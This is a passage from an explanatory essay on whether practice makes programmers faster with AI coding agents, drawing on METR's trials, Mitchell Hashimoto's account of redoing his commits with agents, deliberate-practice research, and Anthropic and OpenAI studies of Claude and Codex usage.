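A likely reason is that they never did the same task both ways. Someone who finishes a task in two hours with AI doesn't know whether it would have taken 90 minutes or three hours by hand. They may remember the moment when forty lines of working code appeared and forget the many short interruptions to make corrections.

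This makes it hard to learn from experience. A programmer who believes that AI saves them 20% of their time has little reason to change how they use it. If they actually went from 19% slower to 18% faster, they could believe in a 20% saving throughout and never notice the improvement. They would also be unable to tell which new habits had helped.

Programmers can run a small version of METR's trial on themselves. For each task, they write down how long they expect it to take by hand, toss a coin to decide whether to use AI, and record the time. The table shows roughly how many tasks one person would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real time saving, if their times vary as much as those in METR's first trial.

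| True saving with AI | Tasks needed | Time needed at ten tasks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26 | under 3 weeks |
| 30% | 100 | 10 weeks |
| 20% | 250 | 6 months |
| 10% | 1,100 | over 2 years |

A person can therefore find out fairly quickly whether AI halves the time their tasks take. To detect a saving of 20%, they would need about as many tasks as all 16 of METR's programmers did together, and the AI model would probably change before they finished. Finding out whether the saving grows with practice takes even longer, because this requires comparing two uncertain estimates.

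If programmers did each task twice, once with AI and once without, the trial would need fewer tasks, because a task's difficulty would affect both times. But whichever method came second would have an unfair advantage, because the programmers would already know how to solve the problem.

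## Learning by doing the work twice: Mitchell Hashimoto's account

Mitchell Hashimoto did his tasks twice, once by hand and once with an agent, to learn to use the agent rather than to measure it. He left HashiCorp in 2023 and has since worked mostly on Ghostty, a free terminal program (a window for typing commands to a computer). *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026) describes how he went from sceptic to daily user of AI. He says he usually has to force himself through the early phases of adopting a tool because he already has a way of working that he likes.

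### Poor results at first

Hashimoto's first success with a chatbot came when he pasted a screenshot of another program's command menu into Google's Gemini and asked for code to reproduce it. Gemini wrote the code in seconds, and he used it in the Mac version of Ghostty with only slight changes. But on other tasks, especially in projects with a lot of existing code, the results were often poor. Copying code and error messages back and forth was much less efficient than working by hand.

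He then tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had to touch up everything it wrote, which took longer than doing the job himself. Blog posts and videos didn't help much. An engineer writing for the delivery company DoorDash also found Claude Code worse at first than Cursor with equivalent models, because the engineer could no longer review every change directly. The difference probably came from the new way of working, since the models were equivalent.

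### Redoing his own commits

Hashimoto kept using agents and made himself redo all his manual commits (saved sets of changes to a program) with them. After writing each one by hand, he tried to get an agent to produce an equally good version that worked the same way, without showing it his own. He called this excruciating because it kept him from getting things done.

Hashimoto learned to give the agent small, clearly defined tasks. When a request was vague, he had the agent make a plan in one session and carry it out in another. He also found that an agent usually fixes its own mistakes if it has some way to check its work. He acknowledges that other people had already published these lessons, but he thinks he understood them better because he discovered them himself. That fits Jovanovic and Nyarko's argument that a manual can teach only part of a skill, and that workers have to infer the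 rest from their own jobs.

Part of his improvement came from learning when not to use an agent, which saved him time on tasks where it was likely to fail. By the end of the exercise he felt that working with agents was as fast as working by hand, but no faster, because he spent most of the time watching them.

### When the gains came

Hashimoto started to get more done when he left agents to work on their own. He used the last 30 minutes of each day to start them on tasks. This also went badly at first, until he found tasks that suited this approach. Agents compared software libraries, tried out vague ideas that he didn't expect to use directly, and sorted through problems people had reported with Ghostty, though he didn't let them reply to anyone. Most finished within half an hour, and their reports helped him get going the next morning.

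Later, he began each day by picking the reported problems that an agent would almost certainly solve. An agent worked through these one at a time while he did something else. He turned off its notifications so he could decide when to check on it.

| What he did | How efficient he felt |
|---|---|
| Asked a chatbot for code | Much less efficient than by hand |
| Began using Claude Code | Slower than by hand |
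| Redid his commits with an agent | No slower, but no faster |
| Started agents at the end of the day | Getting slightly more done than before AI |
| Delegated near-certain tasks in the background | More efficient |

A job that takes an hour by hand might also take an hour with an agent: 10 minutes to brief it, 30 minutes for it to work, and 20 minutes to check and correct the result. A programmer who watches the agent spends the whole hour on the job, but one who does other work during those 30 minutes spends only half an hour on it. A trial that timed the job from start to finish would record an hour in both cases.

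Hashimoto could safely stop watching an agent only on tasks where it was likely to succeed, and he had learned which tasks those were by redoing his commits. The exercise may therefore have made the later gains possible, even though it brought none by itself. If he had judged agents as soon as he finished the exercise, he would have had no reason to prefer them to working by hand.

He also says he wouldn't go back to working without agents even if he were no more efficient with them, because he can now spend his time on the tasks he enjoys. His continued use of agents is therefore only weak evidence that they save him time.

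### Preventing repeated mistakes

Whenever an agent makes a mistake, Hashimoto now tries to change its setup so that the mistake can't happen again. He calls this harness engineering. If the agent keeps running the wrong command, he adds a line to a file of standing instructions. Every line in Ghostty's file is there because an agent did something wrong, and he says the file has stopped almost all of those mistakes. He also writes small programs that let the agent check its own work, for example by taking screenshots. An engineer who builds lending systems, writing on freeCodeCamp, likewise credits structure and automatic checks rather than a smarter model for making an agent work.

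Jovanovic and Nyarko's caution about mistaking investment for practice applies to Ghostty's instruction file. A programmer who joined the project tomorrow would benefit from the file without having learned anything about agents, though Hashimoto needed experience to know what to put in it.

In February 2026 Hashimoto aimed to have one agent running at all times, and he managed it for perhaps 10 to 20% of a working day. By April, according to the podcast Fragmented, he was also sending speculative prompts on twenty reported problems.

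### One feature in sixteen sessions

In *Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature*, Hashimoto (2025) published every session he had with an agent while building a new update notice for Ghostty. The old notice had popped up during an OpenAI product demonstration, and he wanted something less intrusive.

Hashimoto worked out a rough approach himself, then asked the agent to plan only the visual part. The design was promising but had a serious bug that the agent couldn't fix. He later made four more requests to fix it, first a vague one and then others proposing specific solutions, but all four failed. He couldn't fix the bug himself either, so he had the agent move the notice to the bottom corner in the affected windows, which it did well.

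He also threw away the agent's first attempt at connecting the notice to the update system. The code worked, but he saw that the way the program organised its data had led the agent to the wrong approach. He reorganised part of it by hand before going on. A less experienced programmer might have kept the code because it worked.

The feature took 16 sessions, $15.98 in AI fees and about eight hours of Hashimoto's time. He thinks he would have taken longer without AI, mainly because he finds small visual adjustments tedious and AI does them well. He didn't also build the feature by hand, so he can't check this.

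### Practice or better models

The models improved while Hashimoto was practising. In an interview for *Agentic Engineering in Action*, published in June 2025 by the code editor company Zed, he called agents "hopeless" at anything beyond trivial changes in Zig, the language much of Ghostty is written in. He worked around this by having the AI write in another language and translating the result himself. By February 2026 he was using newer models and leaving agents to solve reported problems in the background.

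If the length of task that models can complete doubled at the rate METR reported in November 2026, it roughly quadrupled between that interview and his essay, though growth may have been slower during that period. Someone who skipped the exercise and started in February 2026 might have reached the same results much faster. Hashimoto says he constantly has to revise his view of what agents can't do.

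Hashimoto doesn't say how many commits he redid, how long they took or when each step began. METR's first trial showed how badly programmers can misjudge their speed with AI, so he could have lost or gained a sizeable amount of time while judging himself "no slower". His reputation doesn't make the estimate much more reliable, since Ericsson notes in *Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance* that experience, reputation and perceived mastery are only weakly related to how well people perform.

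Hashimoto's description of what agents got wrong is more reliable than his sense of speed, because he could compare their code with his own. He also admits to a long period without any gain, which makes his account more credible. When he wrote the essay, he didn't work for, invest in or advise any AI company. He has since announced a new company that will make terminal software (Hashimoto, 2026, *Superlogical*). Many programmers run agents in terminals, so he may now have some commercial interest in the use of agents.

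### How the exercise compares with deliberate practice

Hashimoto's exercise resembles what psychologists call deliberate practice. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) used the term for activities designed to improve a person's performance. They distinguished it from work, which people do for a reward, and play, which they do for enjoyment. They argued that people learn best when they make an effort, get immediate feedback and repeat similar tasks that suit what they already know.

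Ordinary work rarely provides those conditions. A baseball batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game but several hundred in a practice session of the same length. Mistakes at work also have consequences, so people stay with methods they trust. Ericsson and colleagues mention experienced software users who keep to a small set of commands, much as Carroll and Rosson's production bias would predict. But experienced people can still improve when they have a reason to. In one study, typesetters with around ten years' experience improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks after their employer offered a bonus for better performance.

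Hashimoto had just written a correct solution himself, so he could see at once where the agent's version fell short. He repeated the exercise on similar tasks. A failure pointed to his instructions or to the agent rather than to a gap in his own understanding of the problem. But knowing the solution also makes it easier to write exact instructions, so briefing an agent on a new problem is harder than it was in this exercise.

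Hashimoto had no teacher, so his exercise would not count as deliberate practice under the definition in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019). The paper reserves that term for individual training under a qualified teacher. It calls practice that people design for themselves "purposeful" and simply doing the job "naive" practice. Music teachers can draw on centuries of experience with training methods, but nobody had that kind of knowledge about coding agents.

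The exercise also takes a lot of time. If a job takes 60 minutes by hand and 75 with an agent, doing 20 jobs both ways takes 25 hours more than doing them only by hand. Doing them only with the agent takes five hours more. If every later job is ten minutes faster than it would be by hand, it takes 150 jobs to make up the time lost by doing the work twice, and 30 to make up the time lost by using only the agent. Doing the work twice therefore has to teach much more than using only the agent to be worthwhile. Hashimoto was working on his own project, without an employer waiting for each commit.

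### How much practice explains

Psychologists disagree about how far practice explains who performs best. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies, with 11,135 participants, that compared how much people had practised with how well they performed. It counted practice that people had designed for themselves, which would include Hashimoto's exercise. In the corrected results, given in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020), practice explained 14% of the variance in performance, a measure of how much people differ. The share was 24% for games, 23% for music and 20% for sports, but only 5% for education and 1% for professions.

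A figure of 14% means that, if practice and performance both follow a bell curve, the more practised of two people picked at random will also be the better performer about 62% of the time. If practice and performance were unrelated, it would be 50%. For professions it is about 53%, but that estimate comes from only 321 people, including programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers.

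In their original analysis, Macnamara et al. found that practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, and 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an in-flight emergency. Working with an agent may be closer to the unpredictable activities, because an agent can respond differently to the same request and the models keep changing.

These percentages describe differences between people, not how much one person can gain by practising. Hambrick and colleagues make this point with the example of a student who could remember 7 random digits at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. So the results don't contradict Hashimoto's report that he improved, but they suggest that another programmer could do the same exercise and end up much better or worse. Chess players in one study needed anywhere from about 3,000 to 23,600 hours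 of practice to reach master level.

Ericsson and Harwell reject the 14% because many of the studies counted activities they don't consider deliberate or purposeful practice. When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after they corrected for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson had earlier rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some he had previously cited to support his own theory.

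A selection effect could inflate both sides' estimates. The psychologist Robert Sternberg pointed out in 1996 that people stop doing what they do badly, so good performers may have practised more because they were already good.

### Cheaper ways to practise

Few programmers have time to do all their work twice. In *Read Less, Steer More*, Edward Yang (ezyang) suggests a much quicker way to learn. When junior programmers he was coaching wanted to get better at reading the code that agents write, he told them to read less of it and to direct the agent more firmly, as if it were a very fast typist. But he thinks beginners should spend some time with automatic acceptance turned off, reading every edit as it appears, to develop an intuition for what the models do. Unlike Hashimoto, they have no correct version to compare the edits with, so they have to recognise mistakes unaided.

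In *Intentional Overuse Is an AI Coding Learning Strategy*, Patrick Debois recommends using AI for everything for a while, including tasks it will probably do badly, to find its limits. He advises people to include tasks they already know how to do, so they can judge the results, and to keep a written log of failures. When an attempt fails, he tries again with better instructions instead of finishing the job by hand. In some sessions the fifth attempt worked, he believes because he had finally given the agent what it needed.

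He may be right, but a fifth attempt can also succeed by luck. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time regardless of its instructions, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five attempts will succeed. The user will then be tempted to credit whatever they changed last. Debois's advice to change one thing at a time helps only if the user also repeats the successful attempt to see whether it works again.

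Debois recommends overusing AI assistants on real work with real deadlines, which seems risky. He caught himself approving changes he didn't fully understand because they had passed their tests. One of his readers tries risky experiments in a disposable project kept next to the real one. Debois doesn't recommend overuse as a permanent way of working, and Hashimoto's work on his update notice shows why, because after four failed requests he did better by changing the design than by trying a fifth.

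### Sharing the learning inside a company

In a company, people can also use what their colleagues have learned. Will Larson, who leads engineers, describes in *Facilitating AI adoption at Imprint* how he began with a few small projects of his own, each taking two to ten hours, to learn how agents work. He then put the prompts for all the company's agents into one database that every employee can read. Nearly all of these prompts include an instruction for the agent to link to its prompt in its messages, so anyone who gets a poor answer can find the prompt and usually improve it.

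About once a month, Larson checks who uses the AI tools. He asks frequent users how they use them and asks the others what is stopping them. He calls the second group "rational non-adopters" and thinks they often lack only some knowledge that is easy to supply.

Sometimes a change to the tool removes the need to learn. People writing prompts at Imprint had to look up the codes that the messaging program Slack uses for people and channels. Larson got used to doing this, but most others didn't, so he built tools that let the agents do it. But he says the learning curve for important work is still high, and successful projects have needed close help from people experienced with agents.

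Larson's evidence is mostly about adoption. He worries that companies will try to look as if they are adopting AI rather than to get more done. He also says the remaining non-users are still wrong to think the tools don't help them. But usage records can't establish that the tools would help, because people may use a tool every day without getting more done.

### Serious users who found little gain

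People who practise for months and gain nothing have little reason to write an essay about it, so published accounts probably make practice look more effective than it is. Dan Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026) quotes Em Chu, an engineer who works on compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Chu finds the tests that AI writes worse than the imperfect ones already there, and says models are "painfully bad" at trying the odd combinations that reveal faults. This complaint is about one kind of work, and Chu may well save time with AI on others.

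Luu uses agents heavily and agrees that they write poor tests when simply asked for tests. When he looked into why other people praised the tests, he found that those people had done almost no testing before. Two people can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same tool even if they are equally skilled at using it.

Luu gets better results by having AI write programs that test software with large numbers of random inputs. He learned this method during a decade at a company that designed computer chips, so some of his success with agents comes from skill he already had. He still has to direct the AI closely, because on its own it misses obvious cases. He says he can almost never find good evidence on whether to adopt the new ways of working with AI that people recommend.

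In METR's first trial, AI slowed down one programmer who had already used Cursor for more than 100 hours. This case is clearer, and it doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Nobody recorded whether the programmer spent those hours only on ordinary work or also did anything like Hashimoto's exercise.

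## What longer use changes: records from Claude and Codex

AI companies can see how all their customers use a product, so their records cover far more people than a trial or one programmer's essay. Anthropic and OpenAI published studies of these records in 2026. Both companies sell the products they studied, and outsiders can't read the conversations behind the figures.

For its March *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from 5 to 12 February on Claude.ai, its chat website. The researchers compared experienced users, who had signed up at least six months earlier, with newer ones. Experienced users' conversations succeeded 73.1% of the time and newer users' 66.7%, according to the trade news site PPC Land, which published figures from the report.

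Both groups used Claude in the same week, so better models can't explain the gap, but the groups could differ in many other ways.

### What the controls remove

Anthropic used regressions, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other respects, to see how much of the gap remained.

| Comparison | Gap in success rate | Differences it removes |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | about 5 points | None |
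| Within the same task | about 3 points | The kinds of task people bring |
| Within the same task, with all controls | about 4 points | Also the model, language, country and type of use |

For the second comparison, the researchers sorted conversations into narrow groups, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, and compared new and experienced users within each. Without this step, people could look skilled just because they ask for things Claude does well. The gap fell from 5 points to 3, which suggests about two-fifths of it comes from differences in the tasks.

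But choosing suitable tasks is part of delegation judgement. If people learn through use which tasks to bring to Claude, this control removes some of the learning the study is meant to measure. It removes a distortion if people bring different tasks because they have different jobs. The data don't show which is the case.

The other controls account for differences such as experienced users choosing a stronger model. Adding them raises the gap slightly, to 4 points, so those differences don't seem to explain why experienced users are more successful.

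Tasks still vary within a group. One person may ask Claude to value a listed company with published accounts, and another may ask it to value a start-up with no sales.

A gap of 4 percentage points means one more successful conversation in every 25. If each failure means doing an hour's work by hand, then by the break-even rule for delegation, the higher success rate saves about two and a half minutes per task. Experienced users may also save time by writing instructions faster or checking answers more efficiently, but the success rate doesn't measure this.

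### Three explanations for the same gap

The 4-point difference could come from learning, but it could also arise because people who signed up before August 2025 may have been more technical, or better at explaining what they wanted, from their first day. If early adopters had always succeeded 73% of the time and later adopters 67%, the February data would look the same.

The new users may also have been unusual. Anthropic notes that the sampling week overlapped with its Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. The results were similar when the researchers defined long tenure differently, but changing the six-month cutoff still leaves the newest users in the comparison group.

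The third possibility is that people for whom Claude worked badly had already stopped using it. Suppose 100 people sign up. Claude succeeds 77% of the time for half of them and 57% for the rest, an average of 67%. Six months later, 40 people from the first half and 10 from the second still use it. Their average is 73%, although nobody has improved.

The average can lean towards satisfied users even if nobody leaves, because people may use Claude more when it suits them. The researchers sampled conversations, so a person who has ten a week counts ten times as much as a person who has one.

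Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may differ from later ones and that it can't see people who quit. It expects to separate these effects from learning as it collects more data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* goes further and concludes that skill improves with practice. Peter McCrory, one of the report's lead authors, draws the same conclusion in a comment quoted by PPC Land, describing someone who at first treats Claude like a search engine and gets very different results six months later. That may happen, but the study compared different people in one week and didn't follow the same people over time.

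The report also gives success rates for only two groups. It has no curve for success, despite the words "learning curves" in its title, so readers can't tell from it whether people start slowly or how long any improvement takes.

### Claude as the judge

Anthropic measures success by having Claude answer a standard set of questions about each conversation, rather than by asking users whether they got what they wanted.

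If Claude makes mistakes equally often for both groups, the true gap is larger than the measured one. For example, if it misjudges one success in ten and one failure in ten, a true gap of 5 points will be measured as 4.

But Claude's mistakes in rating conversations may depend on how people write. Success is easier to recognise when someone states a goal and later confirms that the answer worked than when they get an equally good answer and close the window. If experienced users give more feedback, Claude may rate their conversations as more successful even when the results are no better. It may also miss a plausible mistake like the one that misled the BCG consultants.

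### Knowing the tool or knowing the work

Experienced users may also know more about the work they bring. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who has never written a program could count as an expert by saying exactly which accounting rules a program must follow.

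The strictest measure of success required concrete evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Sessions with apparent novices met it 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and month, among other factors.

Having a software job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

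Knowledge of the task is therefore associated with a difference in success of at least 13 points, compared with 4 points for tenure, although the two studies measured success differently. The March regressions didn't control for this knowledge. If long-standing users know more about their tasks, part of their advantage may come from skill they had before they used Claude.

The expertise ratings have their own weakness because Claude based them on the same transcripts it used to judge success. One clue to expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make a knowledgeable user look like a novice.

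The study also found that when a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. They may have given up too early, or they may have been right that they couldn't rescue the work.

### How experienced users behave

PPC Land reports that experienced Claude.ai users were 8.7 percentage points less likely to give a single instruction and take the result. They were 3.6 points more likely to work on a task with Claude over several rounds, and 3.4 points more likely to use it to learn something. They also used it for work 7 points more often.

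People who had used Claude for longer made more demanding requests. Anthropic estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt, and the estimate rose by almost a year for every year since the user had signed up. AI research and revising manuscripts were among the tasks whose users had been signed up longest on average, while writing haikus and checking sports scores were among those whose users had joined most recently.

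Experienced users may succeed partly because they go back and forth with the assistant. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers found friction between people and Claude to be common but often useful. People saw what Claude had misunderstood, clarified their request and got a better result.

But experience doesn't necessarily cause the habit. Revising a manuscript takes more exchanges than asking for a football score, however experienced the user is. Habits can also change quickly among all users. Between August and November 2025, single-instruction conversations fell from 39% to 32% of all conversations on Claude.ai, The Decoder reports. That drop is nearly as large as the difference between new and experienced users.

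### How people supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to a learning curve, because it compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have had. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, such as changing a file, but users can choose to approve every action automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

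Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work that follows one instruction.

These two changes fit together because a user who approves every step can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt. Once the choir's treasurer lets the agent run without approving each step, she has to stop it herself when she sees it open last year's spreadsheet. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

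This looks like people learning where to direct their attention, but other explanations are possible. Some users may have discovered the setting that turns off permission requests. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that software is easier to test than most other work.

Selection also affects these curves. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been willing to give the agent more freedom from the start. The group with fewer than 50 sessions includes people who tried Claude Code a few times and left.

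The study doesn't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic found that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. By December the staff had both more practice and better models, so either could have contributed to the change.

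Anthropic offers one argument that better models aren't the whole explanation. The longest 0.1% of turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. This is suggestive, but gradual adoption of new models and Anthropic's daily improvements to Claude Code could also explain the steady growth. The longest turns also shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout.

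### Who uses Codex, and how

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. They compared people with personal accounts, people whose employers had accounts, and OpenAI staff. The table gives figures for June 2026. The first row covers everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex, and the other two cover only Codex users.

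| | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Ran two or more agents at once in the past week | 36% | 33% | 89% |
| Used a skill in the past week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

A "skill" is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that Codex follows to do a particular job. A team might write one for its monthly report so that nobody has to explain the format again. The share of Codex users who used any skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Some skills, such as image generation, come with Codex, so a person who uses one hasn't necessarily written down their own way of working.

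OpenAI's staff also ran many more agents at once than outside users did. Nearly 29% of staff had five or more running simultaneously at some point during the week, while most outside users who ran more than one at a time never ran more than two.

Johnston and colleagues argue that context matters as well as the model's capability, because people with the same model use it in different ways. An agent is more useful when it can reach the right files, when managers expect people to use it and when colleagues know how to check its work. OpenAI has all of these advantages. Its staff can use as much AI as they like, know the models well and share what they learn.

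OpenAI's non-technical staff moved their AI work to Codex faster than its engineers had, which supports this argument. In January 2026, legal and recruiting staff did almost none of their AI work in Codex. By early April, it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. The rise coincided with training sessions and a company-wide effort to use Codex, so late starters may have gained from what their colleagues already knew, as Karp and Lee's argument about waiting suggests.

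But the tools also improved during those months, and employees of the company that makes Codex have reasons to use it even when it doesn't save them time. The three groups also differ in more than context, since many people who chat with ChatGPT at home may have no work that needs an agent. The comparison is good evidence that access to a capable model isn't enough to make people delegate, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from training, workplace or type of work.

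### The rise in day-long tasks

Johnston and colleagues also had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

The study doesn't follow the same users over time, so the tenfold increase doesn't show that people learned to delegate ten times as much. Each month's figure covers whoever was active that month, and the total number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June. If the number of individual users also grew fivefold, and the original users stayed and changed nothing, the figure could still reach 25.6% with about 31% of the newcomers making such a request.

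The figure can also rise when people use Codex more often, even if their mix of tasks stays the same. Suppose one request in a thousand is for more than a day's work. Someone who makes 20 requests in a month has a 2% chance of making at least one that long, and someone who makes 300 has a 26% chance.

Better models are another likely cause. Johnston and colleagues mention both improved models and users' growing experience. Anthropic reports that METR, in early results from a separate study of Claude Code, found that newer Claude models saved people significantly more time than older ones.

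The estimates also measure what people asked for, and a request for eight hours' work doesn't mean that Codex completed it.

### Why more output isn't more productivity

By June 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was generating more than 50 times as many output tokens a month as in November 2025. Legal staff were generating 13 times as many. Output tokens are the small pieces of text that a model writes.

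The 50-fold increase in tokens doesn't measure how much more research these researchers did, because an agent writes tokens when it plans, runs commands and corrects its own mistakes, and most of them never appear in the finished work. An agent that fails four times before it succeeds will usually write more than one that succeeds immediately. Johnston and colleagues attribute part of the increase to people moving from chat to agents, which write more for the same request.

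Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined, but its share for the average engineer was only 26.8%. The two figures differ because a small number of heavy users produced most of the tokens, while many of their colleagues didn't use Codex at all.

### Seven people with the same agent

METR tried to measure something closer to productivity, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR divided that estimate by the time each person had spent. Allowing for uncertainty, the estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The table gives the central estimate for each person.

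| Person | Average agents at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Estimated speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 times |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 times |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 times |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 times |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 times |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 times |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 times |

Person A writes detailed plans that include instructions for checking the work. This sometimes lets agents run for one to three hours while A starts others. A often has more than ten sessions open.

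The size of these estimates is hard to believe. Multiplying person A's two averages gives about 130 hours of engineering work per day. METR checked the model's estimates against only 34 human ones. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually too long. When several staff members estimated their own speed, every answer was below the calculated figure.

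METR may also have undercounted the time people spent, making them look more efficient than they were. It counted only ten-minute periods in which someone typed a message, so half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing would add nothing to the total.

Some of the work also had little value. In a sample from one person, tasks they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. The figures leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is 2.5 times as fast overall.

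The differences between people are more credible than the speeds, because many of these errors raise everyone's figure. Person A's estimate is more than five times person G's, although both had the same employer and used the same agent in the same month. Differences in tool skill or in tasks could produce such a gap. The people who saved the most time also tended to use Claude Code for the most hours. They may have improved through practice, or used it more because their work suited it. METR didn't compare the savings with how long each person had been using agents.

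### Why Claude users iterate while Codex users delegate

Experienced Claude.ai users hand over fewer tasks in a single instruction, while Codex users assign increasingly long tasks. These patterns seem contradictory if delegating more is a sign of skill. In 2025 Anthropic suggested that experienced users might delegate more, but its March report found the opposite.

Much of the difference comes from the product. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations that produced the same kind of output. For a blog post or article, the median was 13 rounds in Claude's chat and office-work products and a single prompt in Claude Code. People also left more decisions to Claude Code when both products used the same model, so a stronger model doesn't explain the whole difference.

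People also move tasks between products. The March report found that programming was shifting from Claude.ai to Claude Code. A programmer who starts delegating code to an agent may keep using chat to think through a design. Her chat records would then show more back-and-forth and fewer single instructions, even though she is delegating more work.

Anthropic compared new and experienced Claude Code users in the same week and found that the experienced ones both gave the agent more freedom and interrupted it more. OpenAI compared all active Codex users across different months, so its figures don't show that experienced users delegate more than new ones.

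Codex users also go back and forth. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. People hand over the largest part of a job first and then ask for smaller changes. They would look like delegators if we counted long requests, but like the experienced users of Claude.ai if we counted rounds.

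## Whether training shortens the learning period

Training might shorten the slow start, but few American workers can get it through their employer. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports the results of a November 2025 survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked a representative sample of Americans about AI. Among people with jobs, 39% had used AI tools at work in the past year. About 38% said training in AI was important to them, but only 15.9% said their employer offered any. So at least 22% of workers consider training important but can't get it from their employer.

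Of those who had used AI, 19% said that tasks took them longer because they were still learning. That is about 7% of all workers, which suggests that slow starts aren't limited to programmers. But people may notice that a task took longer without knowing whether more practice would help. METR's programmers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down, so the true share could be higher.

In the same survey, people without training said they would give up an average of 11.4% of their salary for the same job with extensive AI training, though 61% would give up nothing. People who already had access to training said they would need an average of 24.2% more pay to accept the same job without it. The second figure may be higher because people dislike losing a benefit, or because those with training work in jobs where AI is more useful. These answers to hypothetical questions don't show that training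 works.

### What a course would have to achieve

In the worked example of the power law, a job takes 60 minutes by the familiar method and 100 on the first attempt by the new one. If an hour's course teaches as much as the first three attempts, someone who takes it does their first real job in 64 minutes. After ten jobs, they are 24 minutes ahead of the familiar method, including the hour spent on the course, while someone without training is 32 minutes behind it.

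An hour-long course that teaches nothing useful adds an hour to the time people lose while learning. A trial of training therefore has to show that trained people did better work, or did it faster, than similar people who spent the time some other way. It isn't enough to show that they enjoyed the course or wrote longer prompts afterwards.

### Students who taught themselves with ChatGPT

Skill with AI may matter more than grades when people study with it. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves about large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. They randomly assigned some students to study only with the free version of ChatGPT and the others to use anything except AI models. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% of the available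 points and the other group 48%.

Students with more "AI Interaction Competence" gained more from ChatGPT, but those with better grades or more prior knowledge didn't clearly do so. Anand and Idan define this competence as the ability to write precise requests, check the answers and refine them over several rounds, which makes it close to skill with the tool. Beginners in the subject benefited most if they had a lot of this competence.

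This would be good evidence that tool skill is separate from underlying skill, but it's unclear how the researchers measured tool skill. They first list it among the things students rated in a questionnaire before the experiment, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and had not asked students to rate it. The subject of the course is also a problem, because students who are good at using language models may be more interested in how they work. And 20 people dropped out of the group without AI, compared with 9 from the ChatGPT group, so the students who took the exam may no longer have been comparable.

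The experiment also tested two kinds of help for beginners using ChatGPT. One group received a map of the important topics and an order in which to study them. They scored 45%, against 38% for beginners without the map, and their scores varied less. The map seemed to help students with little AI skill most. Chance could explain both results, but they are plausible because beginners may not know what to ask a chatbot, and the map showed them which topics to ask about. However, the map taught them about the subject rather than how to use AI.

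Another group of beginners had to study for four hours a day instead of three. They scored 37%, no better than the 38% of the three-hour group. This is some evidence that more hours with the tool are not enough on their own, at least over three days.

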